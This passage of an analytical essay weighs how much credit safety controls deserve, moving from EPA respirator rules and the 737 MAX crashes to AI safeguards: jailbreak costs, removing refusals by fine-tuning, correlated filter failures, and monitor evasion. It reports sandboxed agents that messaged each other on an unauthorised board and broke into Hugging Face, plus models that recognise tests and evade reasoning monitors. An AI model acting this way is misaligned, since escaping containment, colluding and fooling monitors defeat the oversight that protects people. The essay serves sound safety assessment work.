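In May 2024, EPA issued a procedural rule that extended the new approach to all chemicals. When deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, EPA would not lower its estimate of workers' exposure based on "assumed use" of protective equipment. Respirators could still count later, when EPA decided how to manage the risk. EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride banned 40 uses and allowed 13 under strict exposure limits, which employers could meet partly with respirators.

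Industry groups and two large unions challenged the procedural rule in court. The industry groups wanted EPA to count protective equipment, while the unions thought the rule still allowed it to do so, Lyskawa (2024) reported in *Unions Say EPA Rule Contains Protective Wear Loophole*. The unions had some reason to worry, since a rule that bars EPA from assuming workers wear respirators arguably still lets it consider evidence that they do.

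In September 2025, after another change of administration, EPA proposed to reverse the 2024 rule, which remained in force in the meantime. Mondaq's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation For 1,3-Butadiene* reports that an evaluation the agency published in January 2026 found that 11 of 30 uses of butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, contributed significantly to unreasonable risk for workers. EPA noted that these findings did not account for protective equipment, which might reduce the risk.

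### How often workers wear the equipment

Neither side has good figures for how often workers wear respirators. In comments on EPA's 2020 draft evaluation of methylene chloride, companies said that their workers used adequate equipment. OSHA also requires respirators where exposure exceeds its limits. These are good reasons to think that many workers wear them. But the firms that comment may be more careful than those that don't, and they want a favourable finding.

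In a brief published by NRDC (2021), an environmental organisation, opponents of EPA's first determination argued that the agency had misread OSHA's regulations and had no substantial evidence that equipment would protect workers. EPA itself later argued that some employers break OSHA's rules and that OSHA does not cover some workers. It does not cover the self-employed or, in some states, state and local government employees.

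There is also evidence of poor compliance. OSHA's respirator standard has for years been among the ten its inspectors cite most often. In 2001 the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed about 40,000 private workplaces for the federal research institute on occupational safety, and many of those that required respirators showed signs of inadequate programmes. However, that survey is old, and citations do not measure how common violations are, because inspectors often visit workplaces after accidents or complaints.

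Deaths are also hard to interpret. *Assessment of Methylene Chloride–Related Fatalities in the United States, 1980-2018* (Hoang, Fagan and colleagues, 2021) found 85 deaths, 74 of them at work. The workers who died did not have adequate protection, but nobody knows how many others used the solvent safely because they had it. In July 2025, benzene and toluene fumes killed a worker in a Florida fuel tank. Plant Services' *OSHA cites petroleum tank services contractor for fatal exposure* reports that OSHA accused his employer of several violations, including having no respirator programme for workers who needed full-face respirators. The employer contests the citations, and even if OSHA is right, one death is little evidence of how other employers behave.

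OSHA expects a half-mask respirator to reduce exposure tenfold and a full-face respirator with filters to reduce it fiftyfold, if the employer trains workers and checks the fit. But methylene chloride quickly passes through ordinary filter cartridges, so OSHA requires respirators with their own air supply for it. A worker with the wrong mask could believe she was safe while breathing nearly all of the vapour.

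Even the right respirator protects much less if she sometimes takes it off. If its rated reduction is *F* and she wears it for a share *w* of the time she is exposed, then

actual reduction = 1 / ((1 − *w*) + *w* / *F*)

| Share of exposed time | Respirator rated at fiftyfold | Respirator rated at a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 34 | 91 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |

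A worker who leaves the mask off for one-tenth of the time cuts their exposure less than tenfold, and a better mask hardly helps. An assessor who knows only the mask's rating therefore knows very little about the worker's exposure. Averaging exposure over time also overstates the protection a respirator gives against chemicals that can kill quickly, because one lapse may be fatal.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole workforce. If nine workers in ten always wear the fiftyfold mask and the tenth never does, average exposure falls 8.5-fold, but one worker in ten has no protection. TSCA requires EPA to consider groups with greater exposure, so even an accurate average would not be enough.

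### The East Fork decision

The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered these assumptions in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, decided on 15 September 2026. Companies had challenged the methylene chloride rule as too strict, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had challenged it for leaving out some of the people and harms at risk. The three judges unanimously sided with the companies, struck down both the rule and the 2022 determination behind it, and sent the matter back to EPA.

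TSCA defines conditions of use as the circumstances in which people are known, intended or reasonably expected to use a chemical. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* reports that the court considered personal protective equipment (PPE) plainly one of those circumstances. EPA therefore could not assess workers' exposure as though they wore none. Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* quotes Judge Edith Jones's opinion that the agency had "ignored widespread PPE use".

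The judges did not accept gaps in OSHA's coverage, or the possibility that some employers would disobey, as reasons to ignore the equipment. They found that the data EPA cited did not support its claim that employers were failing to comply.

The holding applies only when substantial evidence in the record shows that workers use protective equipment. In that case, according to *TSCA Upheaval*, EPA must consider the equipment. The agency had such evidence for methylene chloride from comments it received in 2020. The record might be very different for a chemical that small firms use with little supervision.

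TSCA's standard of evidence could also work against companies. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, emphasises that EPA may not dismiss information in the record without robust justification. If a future administration assumed that every worker wore a respirator, and unions submitted evidence that many did not, the administration could lose a case for the same reason. The environmental groups' 2021 brief made much the same argument against EPA's assumption at the time.

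Some of the court's reasoning was much less sympathetic to precaution. It held that Congress had not authorised "anything like a precautionary or lowest possible risk principle" and that an unreasonable risk must be more than some risk. The court also criticised the evidence behind EPA's exposure limits.

| | EPA's limit | OSHA's limit | The court's main criticism of EPA's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
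| Over 15 minutes | 16 ppm | 125 ppm | It came from one study of twelve people |
| Over 8 hours | 2 ppm | 25 ppm | It came from one study of rats, although three human studies were available |

EPA imposed the bans because it doubted that most users could meet these limits. The court found no adequate support for that doubt either. EPA had therefore assumed the worst about employers twice, when estimating the risk and when deciding how to respond.

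The Sierra Club wanted a full assessment of how people living near the plants were exposed through air and water. EPA had done only a screening-level assessment, which found that the methylene chloride rule and other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, adequately addressed most of the risk. The court accepted this, partly because TSCA sets deadlines for evaluations and the science was undeveloped. But in the same judgment it struck down the methylene chloride rule, one of the controls that had justified skipping the full assessment.

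The case may also be weaker evidence about the merits than its outcome suggests. EPA had chosen not to defend some of the policies behind the rule by the time of the oral argument in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). A group of states had filed a brief supporting the agency five months earlier, but the judges did not hear a full defence from EPA itself.

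The decision binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit, where a similar case about another solvent, perchloroethylene, is pending, but EPA is changing its policy nationally. On 4 November 2026 it sent the final version of its new procedures to the White House for review, and Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 23 November. The review can take up to 90 days, or longer with an extension, so it could last into February 2027. Until the new rule takes effect, the 2024 rule remains in force despite conflicting with *East Fork*.

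EPA would do better to avoid both assumptions, estimate how often workers wear protective equipment from evidence for each kind of workplace, and report separately the risk to workers who go without it. If a chemical use appears safe only because of the equipment, EPA could treat the risk as unreasonable without it and then require it. *East Fork* may leave EPA little room to require equipment that the record shows most workers already wear.

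### Rules that credit only some controls

Regulators in other fields have often avoided this kind of argument by specifying in advance which controls count.

EPA does so for chemical accidents. Under 40 CFR 68.25, the operator of a plant with large amounts of a dangerous chemical must estimate how far the harm from a worst-case release would spread. For a toxic gas, the operator must usually assume that everything in the largest vessel or pipe escapes within ten minutes. The operator may count passive equipment, such as a containment wall, that works without people, machinery or any other source of energy, but only if it could survive the accident. For gas escaping inside an enclosed building, EPA's guidance allows the operator to reduce the estimated release rate by 45%.

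The operator cannot count sprinklers or automatic shut-off valves in the worst-case scenario, because they need power or moving parts. The operator may count them in a separate, more likely scenario if they too would survive the event. The worst case is partly a screening test, because the operator faces much lighter duties if it would not reach any place where the public might be and the plant has had no serious recent accidents.

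The preference for passive equipment has one exception. If written procedures limit how full a tank may be, the operator can use the lower amount in its worst case, even though this relies on workers not to overfill the tank. Perhaps this is allowed because workers can follow a filling limit during routine work, whereas they would have to close a valve during an emergency.

Air pollution law allows more credit for human behaviour, but only if the limits on that behaviour are enforceable. A plant's "potential to emit" is the most it could release under its physical and operational design, and this determines which permits it needs. A machine that emits 100 pounds of a pollutant an hour would emit 438 tons if it ran all year, well above the 250-ton threshold at which many kinds of new plant need a detailed federal review. If a permit limits the machine to 4,000 hours a year, its potential to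 emit falls to 200 tons and it avoids that review, but an owner's plan to run it for 4,000 hours would not lower the figure.

Courts have limited how strict EPA can be about crediting pollution controls. In 1979, in *Alabama Power v. Costle*, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals told the agency to take account of control equipment built into a plant. In 1995, in *National Mining Association v. EPA*, the same court held that EPA had not justified crediting only limits that federal officials could enforce, since state controls might also be effective. But inspectors must be able to check a limit. In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific* (1987), a federal court in Colorado gave no credit to general caps on a plant's total emissions, because they were much harder to verify than limits on hours or production.

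Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must write a full environmental impact statement if a federal project would significantly affect the environment. The agency can avoid this by committing to mitigation that keeps the effects below that level. Lawyers call this a mitigated finding of no significant impact. *People Over Wind* prohibits the equivalent step under the Habitats Directive.

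In 1981, the White House Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies to rely on mitigation for a finding of no significant environmental impact only if a law required the mitigation or it had been part of the original proposal. Its 2011 guidance accepted the practice more readily but asked agencies to commit only to measures for which they had legal authority and could expect funding, and to monitor important ones. The Council withdrew its binding regulations in 2025, so practice now depends more on each agency's procedures and on the courts.

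The EU is stricter about pesticides. Under Regulation 1107/2009, it normally refuses to approve an active substance classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen. It can make an exception if human exposure is negligible, meaning that the product is used in a closed system or in other conditions that exclude contact with people. Residues in food must also stay below a very low default limit. Gloves and masks reduce contact but do not exclude it, so they are a poor basis for this exception. The exception does not apply to substances in the equivalent categories for genetic damage.

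| Rule | Must the control work without human action? | Must it be enforceable? | What must someone verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case chemical release | Yes, apart from limits on the contents of tanks | Not expressly | That it would survive the accident |
| Potential to emit | No | Yes | That the plant keeps to the limit |
| Finding of no significant impact | No | Generally | That the agency carries out the measure and that it works |
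| EU pesticide exception | Largely | Yes, through the conditions of approval | That people have no contact and residues stay low |

No single test explains all four rules. A chemical plant's containment wall can get credit without anyone having to enforce its use, because it works even if no one remembers it. A limit on operating hours works only if people follow it every day, so regulators want the power to punish breaches and records that would reveal them. Verification is the only factor that matters under all four rules, although what the assessor has to verify differs.

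### The pilots' response in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when an assessor relies heavily on human action without testing it properly. The plane had software called MCAS that automatically pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated it was dangerously high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could make it push the nose down even when the nose was not too high.

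Boeing recognised this danger but assumed that pilots would deal with it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) September 2019 report on the safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, pull back on the controls, and use the electric trim switches to relieve the force. If the problem continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and cut power to the motor moving the tail.

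That assumption determined how reliable the system had to be. Aircraft certification uses classes of failure, each with a maximum frequency.

| Class | Maximum frequency |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it |

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recover. If it had assumed that they might not, the class would have been "catastrophic", since the result would have been a crash. The lower class allowed the failure to happen up to 10,000 times as often and made it acceptable to depend on one sensor. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019), it also meant that Boeing did not have to carry out some of its more rigorous analyses of what could go wrong.

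Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but the NTSB found that these tests reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other alarms. According to a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in 2012 and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS much more power to move the tail at low speeds, which made the pilots' task harder than it was under the original design.

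On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia. The crew's manuals did not mention MCAS. The captain countered it more than twenty times while alarms sounded and the instruments disagreed, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. All 189 people on board died. The evening before, another crew had met the same fault in the same plane and, with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit, had cut power to the motor MCAS was driving and landed safely.

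The US regulator responded by reminding pilots of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 met the same problem and did cut the power, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the manual wheel. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people died. Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a central part but thought the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's actions, including their failure to control the plane's speed.

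Even a few accidents can refute a claim that a control is almost perfectly reliable. On three known Boeing 737 MAX flights, a false sensor reading activated the flight-control software MCAS, and the crew recovered on one. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the crews' failure rate runs from about 9% to 99%. If the true rate were 9% and such activations happened at the maximum frequency allowed for a major failure, crashes would occur about once in 1.1 million flight hours, roughly 900 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Even on this favourable reading, the evidence contradicts the assumption that pilots were nearly certain to recover.

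But the crashes cannot show how often assumptions about human action are wrong. Investigators study an assumption after it contributes to a disaster, but they don't report on the many flights where pilots respond correctly. The three flights were not a random sample either, since two involved the same plane. The crashes also don't isolate the effect of giving pilots credit early, because Boeing made other choices that may have mattered, such as relying on one sensor, leaving MCAS out of the manuals and using an unrealistic test. If it had credited the pilots only at a later stage, based on the same test, it might have reached the same wrong answer.

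Aviation still relies on pilots, often with good reason. Airline crews repeatedly practise engine failures during take-off in simulators, so they know what one feels like. The MAX crews had not practised for MCAS, and its symptoms were confusing. When the US regulator allowed the plane to fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training that covered MCAS. It also required software changes, so MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and cannot push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up. The plane still relies on pilots as a protection, but much less than before.

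### Which controls deserve credit

These cases support giving more credit to controls that need nobody to act, but only because their use is more certain; such controls can still be weak. In American road-safety figures, wearing a seat belt reduces a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%, while a frontal airbag reduces the risk for someone without a belt by about 14%. But only about 14% of Americans wore belts in 1983, so the reduction from belts across all occupants was only about 6%, less than half of what an airbag would have achieved.

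States began to require belts the following year, and police enforced the laws. About 91% of Americans now wear them, so the same calculation gives about 41%. This figure is approximate, because people who wear belts may also drive more carefully. But it shows that a control that depends on human behaviour can deserve more credit than a passive one once enforcement and habit have made it common. An assessor in 1983 still should not have credited belts with a usage rate the country reached only decades later.

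An assessor therefore needs evidence about how often people will use a control and how well it works when they do. The best evidence about use comes from observation, since an employer's written policy does not show how often workers take off their masks. If nobody has observed how often a control is used, an enforceable requirement with regular inspections is a reasonable basis for some credit, particularly if a lapse would be visible. Evidence about effect should come from the conditions in which the control has to work. Boeing's simulator tests did not reproduce those conditions, and neither would a respirator's laboratory test if workers' masks did not fit.

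How much time people have to act also matters. A plant operator who forgets a filling limit in the morning may notice by the afternoon, but the MAX crews had only minutes or seconds. An emergency response should get little credit unless people have rehearsed it with the distractions they would face in a real emergency. If one missed response would be fatal, the risk also grows with the number of times a response is needed, as it does with repeated attempts to jailbreak a model.

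Some controls also disappear after approval, like the methylene chloride rule that EPA had counted on to protect the plants' neighbours. Making a control a condition of approval guards against this, because permission to operate ends if the control does. A company can then receive credit for a new control that lacks a long record, provided someone checks that the control is being used and can stop the activity in time. An output filter on an AI model runs automatically, so the main uncertainty is how well it works against people trying to get past it.

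## Whether the effect of AI safeguards can be measured

To earn credit for a safeguard, a developer has to show how much more dangerous the model would be without it. The obvious way to do this is to test the model with and without safeguards and compare the results.

Both tests tend to make the model look safer than it is. The test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do with unrestricted access, for example after stealing the model. Testers may not know how to get the model's best performance, so its true ability may be higher than its score. The test with safeguards estimates what an attacker could do through the public product. Bowen and colleagues point out that this estimate is also a minimum, because nobody can try every jailbreak.

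Testers can understate the effect of safeguards by underrating the unprotected model, or overstate it by missing a jailbreak, and overstating it is the greater danger. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 harmful tasks without safeguards and 2 with them, so the safeguards appear to reduce completed tasks fortyfold. If testers underrated the unprotected model, it could at most complete all 100 tasks, which would make the reduction fiftyfold. But if they missed a jailbreak that lets attackers complete 20 tasks, the reduction is only fourfold.

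### Four combinations of ability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether the unprotected version is dangerous and whether the public version refuses dangerous requests. Their advice depends partly on who gets the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run a private copy.

| Without safeguards | Public version | What they would permit |
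|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | Public access, and probably release of the weights |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | Probably release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Dangerous | Refuses | Access through the developer's servers, with restrictions, but no release of the weights |
| Dangerous | Often complies | No deployment until the safeguards improve |

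They tried this on four models from 2024. Companies keep unprotected versions private, so the researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the public versions to answer. To measure refusals, they had an AI model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that a weapon-maker might send. They kept the 39 that a safety filter rated unsafe, and an automated grader judged the answers.

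| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Whether a model is safe to release depends as much on the choice of accuracy threshold as on the measurements. If 60% accuracy is unacceptably dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any deployment, while o1 may be safe to offer through OpenAI's servers, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even with their weights public. If accuracy up to 80% is acceptable, all four may be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are only a warning about later models.

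Bowen and colleagues rightly present these figures as an illustration, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers. The requests were also plain questions, so the results show how the models treated someone who simply asked. Bowen and colleagues want separate tests for how models treat someone determined to get past a refusal.

### What developers disclose

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025, few contained tests of models both with and without safeguards. Google gave results only for the protected version of Gemini 1.5, although customers could easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models, without defining the term, and gave no results for the public version. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which did not specify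 the version tested. OpenAI's report on o1 was the exception, with detailed results for both versions. Outside testers mostly had access only to protected models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives more detail than the company used to, with separate results for the model's own refusals, the monitors around it, and attacks on the whole system. Without the monitors, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of severe biology prompts, compared with 4.2% for its predecessor.

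OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, with separate chapters on capabilities and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that, after the new models' resistance to jailbreaks got worse, it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

Outside testers also get more access than they used to. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the model without OpenAI's server-side safeguards, when it occasionally gave potentially hazardous information. SecureBio later tested the safeguards too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the protections against cyberattacks that the public version has. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI had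 predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. This result is strong evidence of the danger without protections, but it doesn't show how much the public protections reduce that danger.

Measuring the effect of safeguards requires running the same tasks with and without them. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, using the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it completed 10.0%, so blocking reduced the completion rate by a factor of about eight against this attack. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, and the rate fell to 0%. That result applies to one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about.

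### How much effort an attack takes

Some jailbreak probably exists for every model, so many testers now measure how hard it is to find one. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

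Safeguards took longer to defeat as they improved. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert defeated the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second's took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

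Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, so this comparison shows safeguards near their best. AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into their defences.

FAR.AI, the research organisation where Bowen works, has since quantified the effort. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, built software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

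| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, so probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, so probably over $14,000 |

The prices are for a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's software. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The misuse safety case described earlier covers novices with up to $30,000, which is enough to pay even the highest price of $14,000 for a jailbreak.

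AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol were much worse. In every round of testing before the launch, AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI had given them advantages that real attackers lack, such as seeing the monitor's reasoning and learning immediately what it had flagged. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

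An assessor would give these safeguards substantial credit after reading only FAR.AI's results, but might give them very little after reading only AISI's. Both tests are useful, FAR.AI's for showing what happens when someone recombines known tricks and AISI's for showing what skilled people can do when they know how the defences work. A safety case needs to specify which attackers it covers before using either result.

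### Safeguards on a copied model

All of these measurements apply only if the developer controls the model. A person with a copy of the weights can switch off the monitors and, as AISI found, remove the trained refusals with few resources. After Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models to be more compliant, the models refused far less and kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions.

Refusal training on an open-weight model deserves almost no credit against anyone willing to remove it. The same is true of refusal training on a stolen model, which is why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats protecting the weights as a separate mitigation.

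Removing dangerous material from the training data may be more durable, because the model never learns what an attacker wants to recover. AISI describes early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but it's not yet clear how precise or effective it would be in practice.

Attackers can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. They train another model on its answers, which is called distillation, and the new model does not inherit the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for such training. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. The test measured only the extraction of hidden reasoning, and OpenAI warns that a model trained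 on many harmless coding answers may also learn skills that help with hacking.

### Why good results may not carry over

A safeguard test uses the attacks known at the time, and attackers keep inventing more. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Any credit given to safeguards based on how long a human expert needs to find a jailbreak had to be reconsidered.

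The form of the test can also hide weaknesses. Business Standard reports that in a November 2026 paper Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests, because a model may refuse at first and then comply after several follow-up questions. Anthropic also warned that an AI grader may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning. Both criticisms apply to the refusal figures of Bowen and colleagues, which came from single questions and an automated grader.

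A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. When AISI examined more than 2,700 records of its tests up to 2025, it found no sign that models were deliberately underperforming, although a few noticed the test and changed their behaviour. The problem seems to be growing, as OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

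Mowshowitz suspects that this distorted the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own tests found very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The two may have tested different skills. But if he is right, the estimate of unmitigated risk is too low, and the model's refusals under test may not predict its behaviour in use.

A separate filter is less exposed to this problem because it does not change its behavior when it is being tested. But a capable model may learn to evade it. OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

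### When two safeguards fail together

Engineers multiply the risk reductions from two protective layers only if the layers fail independently. AI safeguards may not fail independently. If a developer builds its filter from a model similar to the one it protects, and trains both on similar examples, a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals separately from its filters to reduce this risk.

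The cost of shared weaknesses is easy to calculate. Suppose refusal training and a filter each miss a share *p* of harmful requests, and write *ρ* for the correlation between their failures, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always fail together. Then

share that gets past both = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each layer misses 1 request in 10, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Requests that get past both | Extra credit for the second layer |
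|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | Tenfold |
| 0.1 | 1 in 53 | 5.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 1 in 27 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 in 18 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | None |

The invented model needs a hundredfold reduction in risk. If the failures of its two safeguards have a correlation of only 0.1, its risk is nearly twice the limit. Attackers make this worse because they search for requests that defeat both safeguards, so a correlation measured on ordinary harmful prompts will be too low.

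The best way to measure how much a second layer of safeguards reduces risk is to test it on attacks that have already beaten the first. OpenAI came close to this when it tested its blocking against a working jailbreak, since the model was almost as useful as it had been before the jailbreak.

### The Hugging Face incident

Developers also rely on sandboxes to contain models, especially when testing hacking ability, which requires asking the model to do something dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's containment failed during such a test.

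Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

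A safety case that treated each agent's isolation as a separate barrier would have been badly wrong, because once the agents could communicate, a discovery by one could help hundreds of others.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise its agents' role. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began. Without safeguards, the invented model would use up its yearly risk allowance in less than half of those nine days.

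The incident is also a reason for caution about capability tests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relies on reporting by CyberScoop, links the summer's break-ins to OpenAI's 5.6 models. On 9 July, two days before the attack, OpenAI had reported that these models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. That finding may have been accurate, since Hugging Face may not have been well defended, but it was a poor guide to what hundreds of agents could do together.

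OpenAI has since paused some training, tightened its rules on security alarms, and used a simulation of the incident in training GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security professionals. That model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI announced stronger containment for internal training and testing, and more monitoring for unauthorised actions by its models.

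These are sensible responses, but training on a copy of one incident may only teach a model to avoid that incident. One failure also doesn't show how often containment fails, because developers rarely report runs where nothing went wrong. The failure does refute any claim that OpenAI's containment was almost perfect. To get substantial credit for the new version, the company would need results from agents that were trying to escape.

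### The case for partial credit

Defenders of safeguards can reply that these failures justify giving safeguards less credit, but still some. FAR.AI found that attacking Claude Fable 5 would likely cost more than 200 times as much as attacking Grok 4.5. An assessor who gave neither model any credit would ignore this difference and leave developers with less reason to pay for better defences.

Developers can also improve safeguards after release, which is harder with a containment wall. OpenAI says it watches for new jailbreaks, has a team that responds to them quickly, and can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. It retests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and has trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. OpenAI also reports that AISI's testing of its biological safeguards has been ongoing since May 2025, rather than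 limited to the periods before particular launches. If these measures fail, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

Delay is valuable too. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. A safeguard that eventually fails may still give software companies time to fix weaknesses or governments time to prepare for an outbreak.

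This reply is a persuasive argument for giving safeguards some credit, but present evidence doesn't justify giving them much. The numbers from the misuse safety case illustrate this. Suppose a novice needs 50 times as long as AISI's expert, or about 350 hours, to get past a safeguard. That is nearly nine weeks of full-time work, which leaves about four months of a six-month project for the attack itself. The chance of success might fall by roughly half, which would justify twofold credit. Bans and patches could justify much more credit by forcing the attacker to start again, but if someone publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers can skip the search.

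Updates also cannot undo harm that has already happened. For example, a developer who bans a user cannot take back instructions the user has already copied. And safeguards do not always improve, as the jailbreak results for GPT-6.2 show.

### How much credit the evidence supports

The strongest published figures are for refusals and monitors on models that the developer controls. On a difficult set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cyber content. If the unprotected model would have complied every time, the monitors cut harmful answers by a factor of about 19 in biology and 5 in cyber. These factors don't measure the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, because an attacker can keep trying.

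| Safeguard | Credit against ordinary misuse | Credit against a skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training on the developer's servers | Up to about seventeenfold for severe biology requests | Little on its own |
| Monitors and filters on the developer's servers | About nineteenfold in biology, fivefold in cyber | Some, mostly as delay |
| Refusal training on open or stolen weights | Some, if nobody removes it | Almost none |
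| Filtering of training data | Promising, but no reliable figure | Promising, but no reliable figure |
| Account bans and identity checks | Plausible, but OpenAI gives no figure for GPT-5.6 | Plausible, but no figure |
| Containment of agents | Not applicable | Not enough to rely on alone after July 2026 |

A developer might combine the first two rows. GPT-5.6 Sol alone gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of severe biology prompts, and its monitors missed 5.2% of their own test set. If those failures were independent, only about 0.3% of harmful requests would get past both, a reduction of more than three-hundredfold. That would be more than enough for the invented model. But if the failures had a correlation above about 0.14, the reduction would fall below a hundredfold, before accounting for repeated attempts. OpenAI could measure the correlation by running its monitors on the unsafe answers the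 model gave.

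## Whether a very low risk can be demonstrated

The developer of the invented model has to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000 a year. Even a test with no failures might not show this, because it rules out only failure rates high enough that a failure would probably have occurred during the test.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has gone through *n* independent trials without failing, and each trial had the same unknown probability *p* of failure. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly take as their upper bound the value of *p* that would have given this record only a 5% chance:

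(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

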